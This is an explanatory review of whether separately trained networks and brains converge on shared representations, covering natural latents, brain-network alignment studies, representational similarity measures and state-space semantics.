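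The theorem assumes that the two models have the same number of dimensions in $f$ and produce identical probabilities for all inputs. It covers only the final layer, which feeds the output, and not the earlier layers, where most comparisons between networks take place. It cannot apply directly to a brain, which has no such final layer with a known formula.

### Natural latents

The conditions in *Natural Latents* are less demanding in one respect, because they allow the other system to store any amount of extra information. John Wentworth and David Lorell consider two agents who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that an agent uses to explain its observations.

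A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions. Mediation requires that $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent once $\Lambda$ is known:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

Redundancy requires that either part alone determine the latent $\Lambda$, so that $\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. For example, let $X_1$ be the first 500 rolls of a loaded die and $X_2$ the next 500. The rolls are independent once the bias of the die is known, and either half gives a good estimate of the bias, so the bias is approximately a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is another example, because any sizeable part of the gas is enough to determine it.

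Suppose Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latent satisfies mediation. Bob's latent must then contain everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common, and by redundancy this includes Alice's latent. Her latent is therefore a function of his. For example, if Alice tracks a room's temperature and Bob tracks both its temperature and its colour, her latent can be recovered from his.

The two conditions are also necessary for the guarantee. Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent, since $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $X_1$. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if $X_1$ determines it. Bob could also use $X_2$, so $X_2$ must determine Alice's latent too.

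The theorems tolerate small errors. In one example, Carol estimates a coin's bias from two batches of 1,000 flips and records whether heads or tails was more common in each. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves only about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Almost all the uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair.

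But many pairs of observations have no informative natural latent. The temperatures of two distant cities may be correlated even though neither temperature alone determines any quantity they share. It is also unsettled when approximate natural latents exist. Wentworth and Lorell had believed that whenever a latent with a weaker, probabilistic form of redundancy exists, a latent of the stricter kind does too, but they found a fatal flaw in their proof for the approximate case. Like Nayebi's theorem, the natural latents result does not specify the form of the translation. Alice's latent is some function of Bob's, but that function may be far from linear.

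### How the premises hold up

No two separately trained networks give exactly the same outputs, so the first premise holds only approximately. This is a serious problem because two models of Roeder's form can have almost identical output probabilities without any linear map between their states, as Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*

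Two classifiers can give nearly the same probabilities even when no linear map relates their internal states. Suppose a classifier places cats, dogs, cars and trucks at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and each class's output vector points the same way with length 10. For a picture of a cat, the scores are 10 for cat, 0 for dog and truck, and −10 for car, which gives cat a probability above 99.99%. A second classifier swaps the positions of dogs and cars. It gives cat exactly the same probability, but makes car a likelier alternative than dog. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is only about 0.0005. But no linear map relates the two arrangements, because cats and cars are opposite each other in the first and at right angles in the second, and a linear map would keep them opposite. With longer output vectors, the divergence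 shrinks towards zero while the states stay the same.

Standard training hardly penalises such a difference, since it rewards confidence in the right answer and the two models disagree only about unlikely answers. Nielsen and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch between image classifiers that performed similarly well on CIFAR-10. They also define a stricter distance, based on the logarithms of the probabilities, and prove that models close by this distance must have similar states. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar states. Next-token prediction may constrain models more tightly than image classification, because a sentence often has many plausible continuations and a language model must get their relative probabilities right.

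The second premise, that systems keep no useless distinctions, also fails in practice. In the experiments by Balcells and colleagues, a separate readout trained on the intermediate states usually predicted the artificial source better than the language model's final output did, so the models held information about the source that they did not fully use. The earlier experiment with Claude suggests a second kind of redundancy, since the model held the language of a passage in one form for answering questions and another for writing. Training penalises wrong predictions, but unless it also penalises unused information, it does little to remove that information.

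In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) give an example of networks that produce the same outputs but differ internally. They studied small networks that draw a picture by turning the coordinates of each point into a colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained others with ordinary gradient descent to reproduce the same pictures. Because the networks' only inputs are coordinates, the researchers could display each unit's activity at every point in the image.

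The bred and trained networks produced nearly identical outputs, but their units differed. In the bred network for a picture of a skull, parts of the network corresponded to meaningful parts of the picture, and changing a single weight could open or close the mouth. In the trained network, changing a weight tended to distort the picture in ways that made no sense. Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' organisation a fractured entangled representation, because it separates related information and mixes unrelated information. They suggest that large models may have the same flaw, but experiments on small networks that each draw a single picture cannot establish this.

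These networks do not contradict the minimality theorems. A network that only turns coordinates into a colour has no history to remember, so the colour to be drawn is all that any layer must contain. Both networks contain it, and the theorems do not constrain what else they contain. When a task needs no memory, equal behaviour therefore implies little about the intermediate steps. Although the two networks draw the same skull, their internal differences make them respond differently to the same kind of change.

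### The world or the learner

If behaviour alone does not force networks to match, their partial convergence may come from structure in the world that any good learner will find. Roger Shepard defended a version of this view in psychology in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science* (1987), where he asked how an animal that has found one edible berry should judge another that looks slightly different.

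Shepard supposed that edible things fill a region of the animal's psychological space, whose size and location the animal doesn't know. Along one dimension, an interval of length $s$ that contains the first berry also contains a second one at distance $x$ with probability $1-x/s$, or zero if $x$ exceeds $s$. The animal has to average over the possible lengths. If their probability density is $\mu^2 s\,e^{-\mu s}$, the result is

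$$g(x)=\int_x^\infty\left(1-\frac{x}{s}\right)\mu^2 s\,e^{-\mu s}\,ds=e^{-\mu x}.$$

Willingness to generalise should therefore fall exponentially with distance. Shepard found that other reasonable assumptions about the sizes gave similar curves, and that the exponential form fitted experiments with both people and pigeons. But the law describes how generalisation depends on distance, not which coordinates define the distance, so a person and a pigeon could both follow it in quite different spaces.

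He later made a claim about the coordinates themselves, arguing in *Perceptual-Cognitive Universals as Reflections of the World* that evolution builds the most general regularities of the environment into the mind. For example, he connected the three dimensions of human colour experience with the three main ways natural daylight varies. However, many birds have four types of colour receptor under the same sunlight, so daylight alone cannot determine the number of dimensions.

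Wentworth's natural latents are a more abstract version of the same explanation. If the world contains a quantity like temperature, different agents have good reason to track it. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, accepts this as one important source of convergence but favours a weaker general explanation, that learners converge because they face similar data and similar pressures. It compares this to convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to swim fast and efficiently, but their shape also depends on having a spine. Squid hunt in the same water without a spine and look quite different.

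According to the essay, the most widespread pressure is the need to save computation and memory. A full physical description of an apple has around $10^{25}$ degrees of freedom, but the apple's position and momentum are enough for most purposes. Almost any system that models moving things should therefore arrive at the idea of an object. More specific concepts may depend on a learner's senses, goals or architecture.

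The essay's main evidence comes from image classifiers. They usually agree with people about ordinary photographs, but a change too small for people to notice can make a classifier mistake an apple for a toaster. Fort and colleagues, whose work the essay describes, trained classifiers to give consistent answers across several resolutions of the same image. The changes needed to fool these classifiers made sense to people. Turning a cloud into a mountain, for instance, meant adding a dark outline and treating the white areas as snow. According to the essay, learners converge on the human-like concept only under this additional constraint. Agreement on ordinary inputs can therefore hide differences that appear when someone optimises inputs to fool a learner.

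Readers of the essay questioned whether the two explanations differ. One argued that the pressures that matter are close to universal, since every learner must predict well with limited time and memory. If so, a concept that every learner reaches under those pressures is natural in any useful sense. The same reader expected even agents with different senses to share many concepts. This argument is strongest for objects and temperature. It is weaker for the classifiers, which already faced pressure to predict well and still learned concepts that diverged from ours.

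Another reader objected that natural abstractions presuppose a natural way of measuring similarity. Colours that cluster tightly when described by their amounts of red, green and blue may not when described by hue, saturation and lightness. A defender replied that information theory does not depend on the choice of coordinates. If the points in a diagram come from two overlapping sources, one can bend the diagram until no clusters are visible and still recover which source each point probably came from. The objector answered that nobody has shown that this method picks out a privileged set of concepts. Even if it does, it is poor support for a shared basis, because bending the diagram preserves the concept but destroys any linear match.

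The dispute matters for AI safety because a language model might share the human concept of goodness on ordinary inputs but diverge from it under strong optimisation. According to the essay, this is a real danger if the concept is only convergent. One commenter traced moral ideas to the evolution of large cooperative groups of primates, and thought that intelligent social insects might not share them. Another replied that instincts determine what people want, not which concepts they have. People have a concept of complete altruism, for example, without being completely altruistic.

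In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell expect learners to use natural latents if they have limited bandwidth or must cope with unreliable individual inputs. Without such pressures, a learner could predict just as well from the raw observations. The relative importance of world and learner is therefore an empirical question, which researchers can investigate by varying one while holding the other fixed. Mahner and colleagues compared vision networks with the same architecture and training images, and found that the training task strongly affected how universal a network's dimensions were.

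## Whether the substrate matters

Learners can differ in materials and wiring as well as in training. Substrate independence is the claim that they share coordinates regardless of such differences.

This claim is obviously true when an engineer copies a trained network from one make of chip to another. The network will pass through practically the same states because it has the same weights. The cognitive universality hypothesis makes the much less obvious claim that a brain and a network that developed separately, out of different parts, would arrive at the same coordinates.

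### Same role, different coordinates

Functionalism, an influential theory in the philosophy of mind, holds that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Pain, for example, is the state that injuries typically cause and that leads to distress and attempts to escape. Hilary Putnam, who defended functionalism in the 1960s before turning against it, argued that an octopus can presumably feel pain although its brain is very unlike ours. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the idea that physically different states can play the same role. David Lewis's *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980) imagines a Martian with a hydraulic mind. When someone pinches the Martian, small cavities in its feet fill with fluid, and it groans and tries to make the pinching stop.

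Even if the Martian is in pain, its states need not share coordinates with ours. Two systems can do the same job without any linear map between their states, as with the two clocks that store the hour at different angles. So a functionalist can deny that different minds share a basis. A philosopher who thinks that only living tissue can feel pain can still accept the shared basis, since a machine's states might have the same coordinates as a brain's without the machine feeling anything.

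Critics of multiple realizability have asked what should count as a different substrate. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999) that philosophers describe mental states more coarsely than brain states. They count pain in people and octopuses as the same mental state, but treat any small difference in tissue as a different brain state. If both descriptions are equally coarse, much of the variety disappears. Lawrence Shapiro used the example of corkscrews. Steel and aluminium corkscrews of the same design pull a cork in the same way, because the metal makes no difference to how they work, while a corkscrew with a different lever mechanism pulls it in a different way. Moving a network to another chip is like changing the metal. Whether a brain and a network differ only in material or also in mechanism is an empirical question, and comparing their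 internal states is one way to approach it.

### Brains compared with other brains

Comparisons within a species give a baseline, because the substrate stays the same. Safaie and colleagues (2023), in *Preserved Neural Dynamics Across Animals Performing Similar Behaviour*, analysed recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys and mice. Electrodes record different neurons in each animal, so the recordings cannot be compared neuron by neuron. The researchers instead reduced each recording to a few dimensions, where the activity traced a path during each movement. They then looked for linear maps that made two animals' paths as similar as possible.

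Animals of the same species that made similar movements had similar paths. After alignment, a decoder fitted to one animal could predict another's movements, including those a monkey was only planning. The same agreement appeared in the striatum, an evolutionarily older structure beneath the cortex.

These results are good evidence for a shared low-dimensional basis within a species, but the researchers' explanation counts against substrate independence. In simulations with artificial networks, they found that similar behaviour was necessary but not sufficient for similar dynamics. They attribute the similarity partly to the programme of brain development that members of a species share. If they are right, there is no particular reason to expect a machine that made the same movements to develop the same dynamics.

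The motor study matched the animals' recordings movement by movement. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) aligned people's brain activity without this pairing, much as vec2vec aligns text models. They used scans of eight people who had each viewed up to 10,000 everyday photographs up to three times. For the alignment, they kept only photographs that just one participant had seen.

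The researchers first built a separate embedding for each person. Each scan covered about 85,000 voxels, many of them noisy, so they gave more weight to voxels that responded consistently when the person saw the same photograph again. They then extracted 128 dimensions that stayed stable across repeated viewings and refined them with a small neural network. This step used only that person's brain data, with no captions or features from a vision model.

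To align two people, the researchers grouped each person's embeddings into clusters and looked for the matching of clusters that best preserved the similarities between them. This gave a rough pairing of photographs, which they used to compute a rotation. They refined the rotation by repeatedly applying it, finding new nearest neighbours and fitting again. Different random starts led to different rotations, so they computed ten for every ordered pair of people and chose the most consistent set, meaning the one in which translating from one person to a second and then to a third came closest to translating from the first to the third directly.

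Eight people make 56 ordered pairs, each with its own rotation $R_{s\to t}$. If all eight share one space, eight rotations should be enough, because

$$R_{s\to t}\approx R_sR_t^{\mathsf T},$$

where $R_s$ carries person $s$ into the common space and $R_t^{\mathsf T}$ leads from there to person $t$. The researchers computed these eight rotations and tested them on 515 photographs that everyone had seen but that had played no part in the fitting. For each photograph, they translated one person's embedding and checked whether the nearest embedding in the other person belonged to the same photograph.

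| How the researchers compared people | Shared photographs used for fitting | Correct photograph came first |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components of the scans, without alignment | None | 0.7% |
| Features of the best vision model as a common space | None | 48% |
| A separate rotation for each pair of people | None | 78% |
| One rotation per person into a common space | None | 82% |
| Rotation fitted on paired responses | Up to 485 | 88.2% |
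| Ridge regression fitted on paired responses | Up to 485 | 88.6% |

Accuracy stayed between 80% and 85% when any one person was left out, compared with 0.2% for guessing. None of 10,000 random relabellings of the photographs did as well as the real alignment. A decoder trained to predict the voxels in one person's raw scans from that person's embeddings kept about 81% of its accuracy, measured as a correlation, when it received another person's embeddings instead.

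The claim of a shared basis requires one map per system into a single space that serves every pair. Here the maps are rotations, which are much more constrained than the adapters in vec2vec. The common space worked better than separate rotations for each pair, presumably because errors in individual pairs averaged out. However, the distances between photographs in two people's embeddings correlated at only 0.63. Some of that shortfall is noise, but the geometries may also differ, because nearest neighbours can be matched correctly without identical geometry. The same procedure also produced all eight embeddings, and Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated its contribution from that of the brains. They chose 128 dimensions because embeddings of about that size identified repeated photographs best, so the number is not a count of the dimensions people share.

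### Predicting brains from vision models

Comparisons between brains and machines usually rely on regression. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) is an early example. It compares vision networks with recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex, or IT, a late stage of the visual system that is important for recognising objects. For each recording site, the researchers predicted the responses $y$ from the network's states $X$ by ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights $w$:

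$$\min_w\ \lVert y-Xw\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

They fitted the weights on 80% of the images and tested them on the rest. A site's response to the same image varies randomly from one showing to the next, and no model can predict that variation. They therefore estimated how much of each site's variance was repeatable and divided the variance the network predicted by that amount. If 60% of the variance is repeatable and the network predicts 30%, its score is 50%.

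Scores of about that size are still typical. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) describes four gaps between networks and brains, beginning with a predictive gap and a geometry gap. The predictive gap is that networks account for only about half the variance of neurons in IT, and have done so for ten years. Mineault cites a 2025 finding by Linsley, Feng and Serre that networks with more than about 70% accuracy at image classification predict these neurons less well than less accurate ones do. Gokce and Schrimpf found that training on more data kept making networks behave more like people, while the match to neurons levelled off. If capable systems all converged on one representation, the match to neurons should have kept improving.

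By contrast, Mahner and colleagues found that, among 162 vision models, those with more universal dimensions better predicted both macaque IT and people's judgements of which objects are similar. The dimensions that recur among networks therefore seem relevant to biological vision. This is compatible with the predictive gap, because the networks could share a core set of dimensions with the brain and still miss half of what its neurons do. But the finding is a correlation across models that mostly learned from pictures taken by people, so the recurring dimensions may reflect what people like to photograph as well as how brains see.

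### High scores from different representations

A linear prediction score can be perfect even when two systems have little in common, because regression can use a direction that accounts for little of one system's variance and ignore the rest. Suppose a brain site responds only to an object's size $s$, and a network has one unit for size and another for colour $c$, with state $(s, 10c)$. Size and colour are independent and each has variance 1. Regression from the network to the brain site gives the size unit a weight of 1 and the colour unit a weight of 0, and predicts the site perfectly. Regression in the other direction predicts the size unit but not the colour unit, so it explains only 1/101 of the network's total variance. Linear CKA between the two is 0.01.

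Correlations between features in the test images can also raise the score. A site that responds to the shape of a cat and a unit that responds to fur will respond similarly to most photographs, but not to a line drawing. Bosch and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gifford and colleagues in which networks that accurately predicted brain responses to natural scenes failed on synthetic images. They also warn that average scores can hide differences, since two networks that each explain half of a brain's responses may explain different halves.

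A more flexible map can match artificial networks to human brain scans much better. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues predicted each person's embeddings from the last layer of four networks. When they allowed only rotations (adjusted for the different numbers of dimensions), the vision network DINOv2 identified the correct photograph 24% of the time. With ridge regression, it reached 51%. Between people, replacing a rotation with ridge regression hardly changed the result (last two rows of the table). This suggests that people's embeddings differ from each other mainly by a rotation, while the network's embeddings are also stretched relative to theirs. The comparison is not quite fair, because the regressions between people had at most 485 photographs to learn from, while those from the networks had thousands. Another layer of the network might also have matched better.

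Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, reversed the usual test by trying to predict the units of vision networks from macaque neurons. Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente* (2026) reports that they recorded 288 sites in the IT cortex of two monkeys, using 1,320 images of ten kinds of object and 300 more in styles such as outlines and drawings. The networks predicted the neurons reasonably well, but the neurons failed to predict many of the networks' units. Prediction between the two monkeys worked equally well in both directions, so the method alone does not create the asymmetry. Larger networks predicted neurons better but were harder to predict from them. The units that the neurons could predict also better predicted how people and monkeys performed in recognition tasks.

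Mineault calls this asymmetry the geometry gap. He takes it to mean that networks represent more dimensions than brains do, perhaps including many fragile features that do not generalise. He notes in support that networks trained to resist adversarial changes to images are easier to predict from neurons. He sees no conflict with the few universal dimensions that Chen and Bonner found, since networks can share a small core with brains and still have many dimensions of their own. His reading may overstate the difference, because recordings from 288 sites can span at most 288 dimensions, while IT contains millions of neurons. Some of the network's units may have counterparts among neurons that nobody recorded. The comparison between monkeys cannot rule this out, because the recordings being predicted were just as limited.

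Untrained networks give another reason for caution. Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025), in *Convolutional Architectures Are Cortex-Aligned De Novo*, tested how well networks without any pretraining could predict responses in the visual cortex of monkeys and people. They trained only the regression that maps network activity to brain responses. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in an image. They became good predictors when the researchers pooled neighbouring positions, so that deeper layers kept less spatial detail, and greatly increased the number of filters. The same changes helped other architectures much less.

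A good regression score does not show that a network and a brain learned the same thing from the world. Some of the resemblance is present before training and depends on the network's architecture, which is a problem for substrate independence. This effect may be specific to regression, however. When Mahner and colleagues looked for recurring dimensions, untrained networks scored near the bottom of their scale, along with random noise. Evidently, a regression can predict brain responses from random filters even when those filters do not organise objects as trained networks do.

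### Reversal learning in people and language models

Comparisons of vision don't show whether more abstract thinking has a common geometry. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave people and language models a task with a hidden rule. On each trial, a participant saw one of four invented words, such as "baf" or "zir", answered "left" or "right", and received $25 or $5 for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. From time to time, all the correct answers reversed without warning. A participant who had learned each word separately would have to relearn all four after a reversal, while one who understood the rule could work out the other three answers from a single mistake.

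Zeng and Wang classified a session as showing inference if accuracy was above chance on the first trial after that mistake. In these sessions, accuracy rose after one error from almost zero to more than 90% in people and about 80% in the models. They call the curves strikingly alike, but a jump was bound to appear in both groups because they selected the sessions by accuracy on the trial where the jump occurs. People showed inference much more often than the models did. Among the open models, larger ones showed inference in a greater share of sessions. These models came from the older Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, so newer models may well do better.

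The researchers used two measures from neuroscience to study the models' internal states. The first, the parallelism score, measures how closely a change of rule shifts the states of different words in the same direction. Suppose the word "baf" has the state (0, 0) under the first rule and (0, 1) under the second, while "zir" moves from (3, 0) to (3, 1). Both shifts are (0, 1), so the cosine between them, and therefore the score, is 1. If "zir" moved to (4, 0) instead, the shifts would be at right angles and the score would be 0. The second measure is how well a decoder trained to identify the rule from the states of some words works on the rest. A decoder trained on "baf" would use the second number in the state. It would also work for "zir" in the first example, but in the second it would not detect the change of rule.

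| Open language models | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder for the rule, tested on other words | 75% | 85% |
| Parallelism of the shifts between rules | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Decoder for the word, tested under the other rule | 99% | 99% |

When a model inferred the rule, it represented the rule more independently of the words, most clearly in the higher layers. Courellis and colleagues had earlier reported a similar change in recordings from the human hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, during a comparable task.

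Zeng and Wang also trained the models further on sequences from the task, which raised the share of sessions with inference from 16% to 76% and made the geometry more regular. In a separate experiment, they trained the models only to make the shifts parallel, not to predict the sequences, and this raised the share to 43%. Applying this constraint to the higher layers improved accuracy by about 21 percentage points, while the 5-point improvement from applying it to the lower layers was not statistically significant. The geometry therefore seems to contribute to the inference. But Zeng and Wang had to group the states by the true rule to compute the shifts, so the training also contained information about what the models were supposed to infer.

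The human participants in this study supplied only behaviour, and nobody fitted an alignment map between the models and a hippocampus, so the comparison concerns only the type of arrangement. If both systems arranged two words under two rules in a perfect parallelogram, an invertible linear map could turn one parallelogram into the other, and they would share a subspace for this small task. A parallelism score of 0.50 is far from perfect. The task itself has this structure, since it combines words with rules, so there is some reason to expect any system that solves it efficiently to separate the two.

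The language models and the hippocampus also differed before the next word appeared. Decoders could already identify the rule in the models with about 90% accuracy, even in sessions without inference. In the hippocampus, an abstract code for the rule during this period was more specific to sessions with inference. Zeng and Wang suggest that the models have an advantage because their input text preserves every earlier trial, while a person has to remember those trials. If so, the architecture affects when the content is present, even if it ends up in a similar arrangement.

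### Shared constraints

Bosch and colleagues propose an explanation for the similarities between brains and networks that does not require a universal representation. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word "Umwelt" for the world as a particular organism perceives it. According to the Umwelt representation hypothesis, what a system represents depends on the constraints under which it develops, including its surroundings, senses, goals, means of acting and energy supply. Systems have similar representations where their constraints overlap, and their representations should differ in useful ways where the constraints differ. For example, mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor and humans have three for colour, but this difference is not a defect in either eye.

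An artificial network has an Umwelt too, and for most current networks it is close to ours. People take the training photographs, name the categories and choose the tasks. Many architectures are also partly modelled on the brain, for instance in processing images in stages. Bosch and colleagues therefore argue that alignment studies have found one cluster of human-like systems, but have not shown that all capable systems would fall into it. They expect that a bee with more brain capacity and more data would still not develop human representations.

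Differences among people support the view that constraints matter more than material. Learning to read produces a region of visual cortex that specialises in written words, and extensive childhood experience with Pokémon has left traces in the visual cortex of adults. The same kind of tissue can therefore develop different representations depending on experience.

The hypothesis is hard to refute because any similarity can be taken, after the fact, as evidence of overlapping constraints. It becomes testable only if researchers specify the constraints beforehand. Bosch and colleagues suggest training networks on data, senses and goals much further from human ones, such as smell or echolocation. If those networks still aligned with human brains, the result would count against Bosch and colleagues' position.

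### What each comparison holds fixed

To isolate the effect of the substrate, researchers would have to change it while keeping the data, task and sensors the same. In the comparisons between brains and machines, nearly everything differs.

| Comparison | Substrate | Data or experience | Task | Sensors or input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor cortex of animals of one species (Safaie and colleagues) | Same | Separate lives | Same | Same |
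| Visual cortex of eight people (Marcos-Manchón and colleagues) | Same | Separate lives | Same | Same |
| Vision networks and macaque IT (Muzellec and Kar) | Different | Different | Different during learning | Same test images, different sensors |
| People and language models on reversal learning (Zeng and Wang) | Different | Different | Same rules | Screen for people, running text for models |
| Vision networks of different architectures (Mahner and colleagues) | Different architecture, same kind of hardware | Same | Same | Same |

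Only the comparison in the last row varies the system's design alone. Architecture made little difference there, as in the experiments by Riechers and colleagues with transformers and recurrent networks. These results favour independence from architecture, but all the networks ran on digital computers and learned by similar methods, and they resemble one another much more than any of them resembles a brain.

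Without a comparable experiment on brains, we can't tell why brains and machines agree in some ways and differ in others. The agreement could come from photographs and categories that people chose. The substrate could explain the half of the variance in IT cortex that networks miss, but the networks' training data and tasks could explain it just as well.

Some evidence suggests that training accounts for part of that gap. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (2026) reports that Benjamin Cowley and colleagues trained networks on the responses of neurons in macaque visual cortex. These networks predicted the responses more than 30% better than competing models, and the researchers could then shrink them to about a thousandth of their size. Because the networks were fitted to the brain's responses, the match isn't evidence that brains and machines converge on their own. But it suggests that an artificial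 network can reproduce more of the brain's responses than it does after ordinary training, so the other models are probably not limited by what they are made of.

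## Whether shared geometry means shared content

Even if a brain and a network passed every test so far, so that a single pair of maps matched both their states and their operations, they might not be thinking about the same things. Under the formal version of the hypothesis, two systems that hold the same content have states with the same coordinates. The converse, that systems with the same coordinates hold the same content, is a separate claim. Philosophers debated this converse claim in the 1990s, using a set of networks with at most ten units between input and output as their test case.

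### State-space semantics

Paul Churchland, a philosopher of neuroscience, proposed that the meaning of a network's state depends on its position in the network's state space, a view known as state-space semantics.

1. The content of a state is its position in the state space, so states that lie close together have similar contents.
2. A state's position consists of its distances from other states, whatever the axes.
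3. Researchers can compare distances across networks, even if the networks differ in wiring or in their number of units.
4. Therefore, two networks can share content even if no unit in one corresponds to any unit in the other.

*How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) lists some evidence for the first premise. Different people largely agree on which things are similar, and they identify a word faster after a related one. They also treat some members of a category as more typical than others. For example, a robin seems a more typical bird than a penguin. These findings make sense if people store concepts as points in a space.

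Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992) that positions in two spaces can't be compared without knowing what the axes stand for. If your concept of a dog and mine both lie at (3, 1), but your first axis stands for size and mine for danger, we have different concepts. A theory that explains sameness of meaning by sameness of position therefore needs an account of when two axes have the same meaning, which is the kind of fact it set out to explain.

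Fodor and Lepore also attacked the theory's holism. If content depends on position relative to everything else, then what I mean by "dog" depends on what I mean by "lightbulb". No two people share all their thoughts, so no two would mean exactly the same thing by any word. Fodor and Lepore argued that this would make communication and language learning impossible. *In Defense of Conceptual Holism* (Pessin, 1995) replies that holism has such problems in principle but can avoid them in practice. To show this, a holist needs some way to measure how close two people's contents are.

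### Networks with different senses

Laakso and Cottrell measured the similarity between two networks by correlating the distances between states in one with the distances between states in the other. Neuroscientists later adopted essentially this method under the name representational similarity analysis. Because it uses only distances, researchers don't need to know what the axes mean.

Laakso and Cottrell tried it on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the samples in one of four encodings, which they compare to the senses of different species. The first encoding gave 12 measurements of a sample's light at different wavelengths, written as decimals. The second wrote the same measurements as 96 zeros and ones, and the third turned each measurement into a bump of activity across five units. The fourth gave only the sample's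 number in the list, which still carried some information about the category because the list was sorted by colour.

A second experiment used only the decimals and a version of the numbering, and varied the number of hidden units (those between input and output). The table gives the correlations between the networks' distances.

| Networks compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same encoding, different starting weights | Above 0.87 |
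| Decimals, zeros and ones, and bumps | Above 0.8 |
| Same encoding, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.93 on average |
| Decimals and numbering, second experiment | About 0.3 |

Networks with the same encoding agreed closely, whatever their size or starting weights. In the second experiment, the distances between hidden states correlated only weakly with those between inputs (0.23 for the decimals and 0.33 for the numbering), so the hidden states were not simply copies of the inputs.

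The agreement across encodings is less impressive, because three of the four encodings were similar to begin with. Distances between the decimal inputs correlated at nearly 1 with those between the bumps, and at about 0.6 with those between the zeros and ones. Only the numbering was very different, and there the correlation between the networks' internal states fell to about 0.3 in the second experiment. Laakso and Cottrell think shorter training was the most likely reason. All the networks also learned to give the same five answers, which would push their states into similar groups.

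Two systems' geometries can also correlate highly when the systems respond to different features, because features such as shape and fur go together in most pictures. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that representational similarity analysis can mislead researchers about mechanism when the stimuli have many features.

### Which point is which

The measure needs labels for the points, though not for the axes. Laakso and Cottrell paired each state in one network with the state that the same colour sample produced in the other. They therefore used a state's cause to identify what it was about, whereas the theory they were defending uses the state's position.

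Churchland adopted their measure in his own defence. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, respond to the idea that similarity of meaning can replace sameness of meaning if sameness proves impossible to define. They had argued in their earlier book that similarity presupposes sameness. For example, if you and I have similar beliefs about dogs because we share nine out of ten, those nine must be the same.

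Fodor and Lepore also raised what *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* calls the collateral information problem, which arises because people have different histories. Suppose you grew up with a friendly dog and I was once bitten by one. In my state space, "dog" may lie closer to "wolf" than it does in yours. We might have different concepts, or the same concept and different beliefs about dogs. To tell which, we would have to separate the relations that define a dog from those that record facts about dogs, and Fodor and Lepore deny that any such distinction exists.

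Defenders of the cognitive universality hypothesis can avoid part of this problem, because they can count shared coordinates without deciding which ones define a concept. But if they do this, they can't justify treating a correlation of 0.93 as a measure of how much meaning two systems share.

Pairing the points looks easier now than it did in 1999. Schnaus and colleagues matched images to words using only the distances within each model, and vec2vec translated between text models without paired examples. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues did something similar with brain scans. When only one pairing fits the distances, researchers don't need to know in advance which points go together.

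### A colour space with a symmetry

There is sometimes more than one way to pair the states of two systems so that the distances between them match. Suppose a system represents four colours as the corners of a square, with red at (1, 0), yellow at (0, 1), green at (−1, 0) and blue at (0, −1). Neighbouring colours are 1.41 apart and opposite colours are 2 apart. If a second system swaps the positions of red and green, all six distances stay the same. Laakso and Cottrell's measure ignores reflections, so it returns a perfect correlation whether one pairs each colour with itself or pairs red with green and green with red.

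Four colours can be paired with four colours in 24 ways, eight of which preserve every distance in the square. Differences in lightness can rule out some of these eight. If yellow is lighter than the rest, say by 2 units along a third axis, only the correct pairing and the one that swaps red and green remain. If green is also 1 unit lighter than red and blue, only the correct pairing preserves every distance, and the red-green swap has a correlation of only 0.56.

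Human colour space does have irregularities of this kind. The most vivid yellow, for instance, is much lighter than the most vivid blue. But they have to be large enough to stand out from the noise. With lightness differences a tenth as large, the red-green swap would have a correlation above 0.999. Classification can also make a space more symmetrical. If a network learns to place its five colour groups at equal distances from each other, all 120 pairings of the groups fit equally well. (Three hidden units do not leave room for this, since at most four points in three dimensions can be equally far apart, but four hidden units do.)

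Perfect symmetry is a problem for state-space semantics even within a single system. Red and green have the same pattern of distances in the square, so distances alone cannot determine which state is about red and which is about green. A defender could add that red things cause one state and green things the other, but then content would depend on more than position. Laakso and Cottrell leave aside whether two people's experiences of red could differ, because they accept that we may be unable to compare experiences.

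Larger sets of concepts should have fewer symmetries. Ramidi and Scharp cite work by Roads and Love in which the correct matching between words, images and sounds became easier to find as the number of concepts grew. A few known pairs also help a lot. In a simulation of early word learning by Aho and colleagues, a learner matched two new words to two new images by comparing how they related to concepts it already knew. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known concepts and about 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing.

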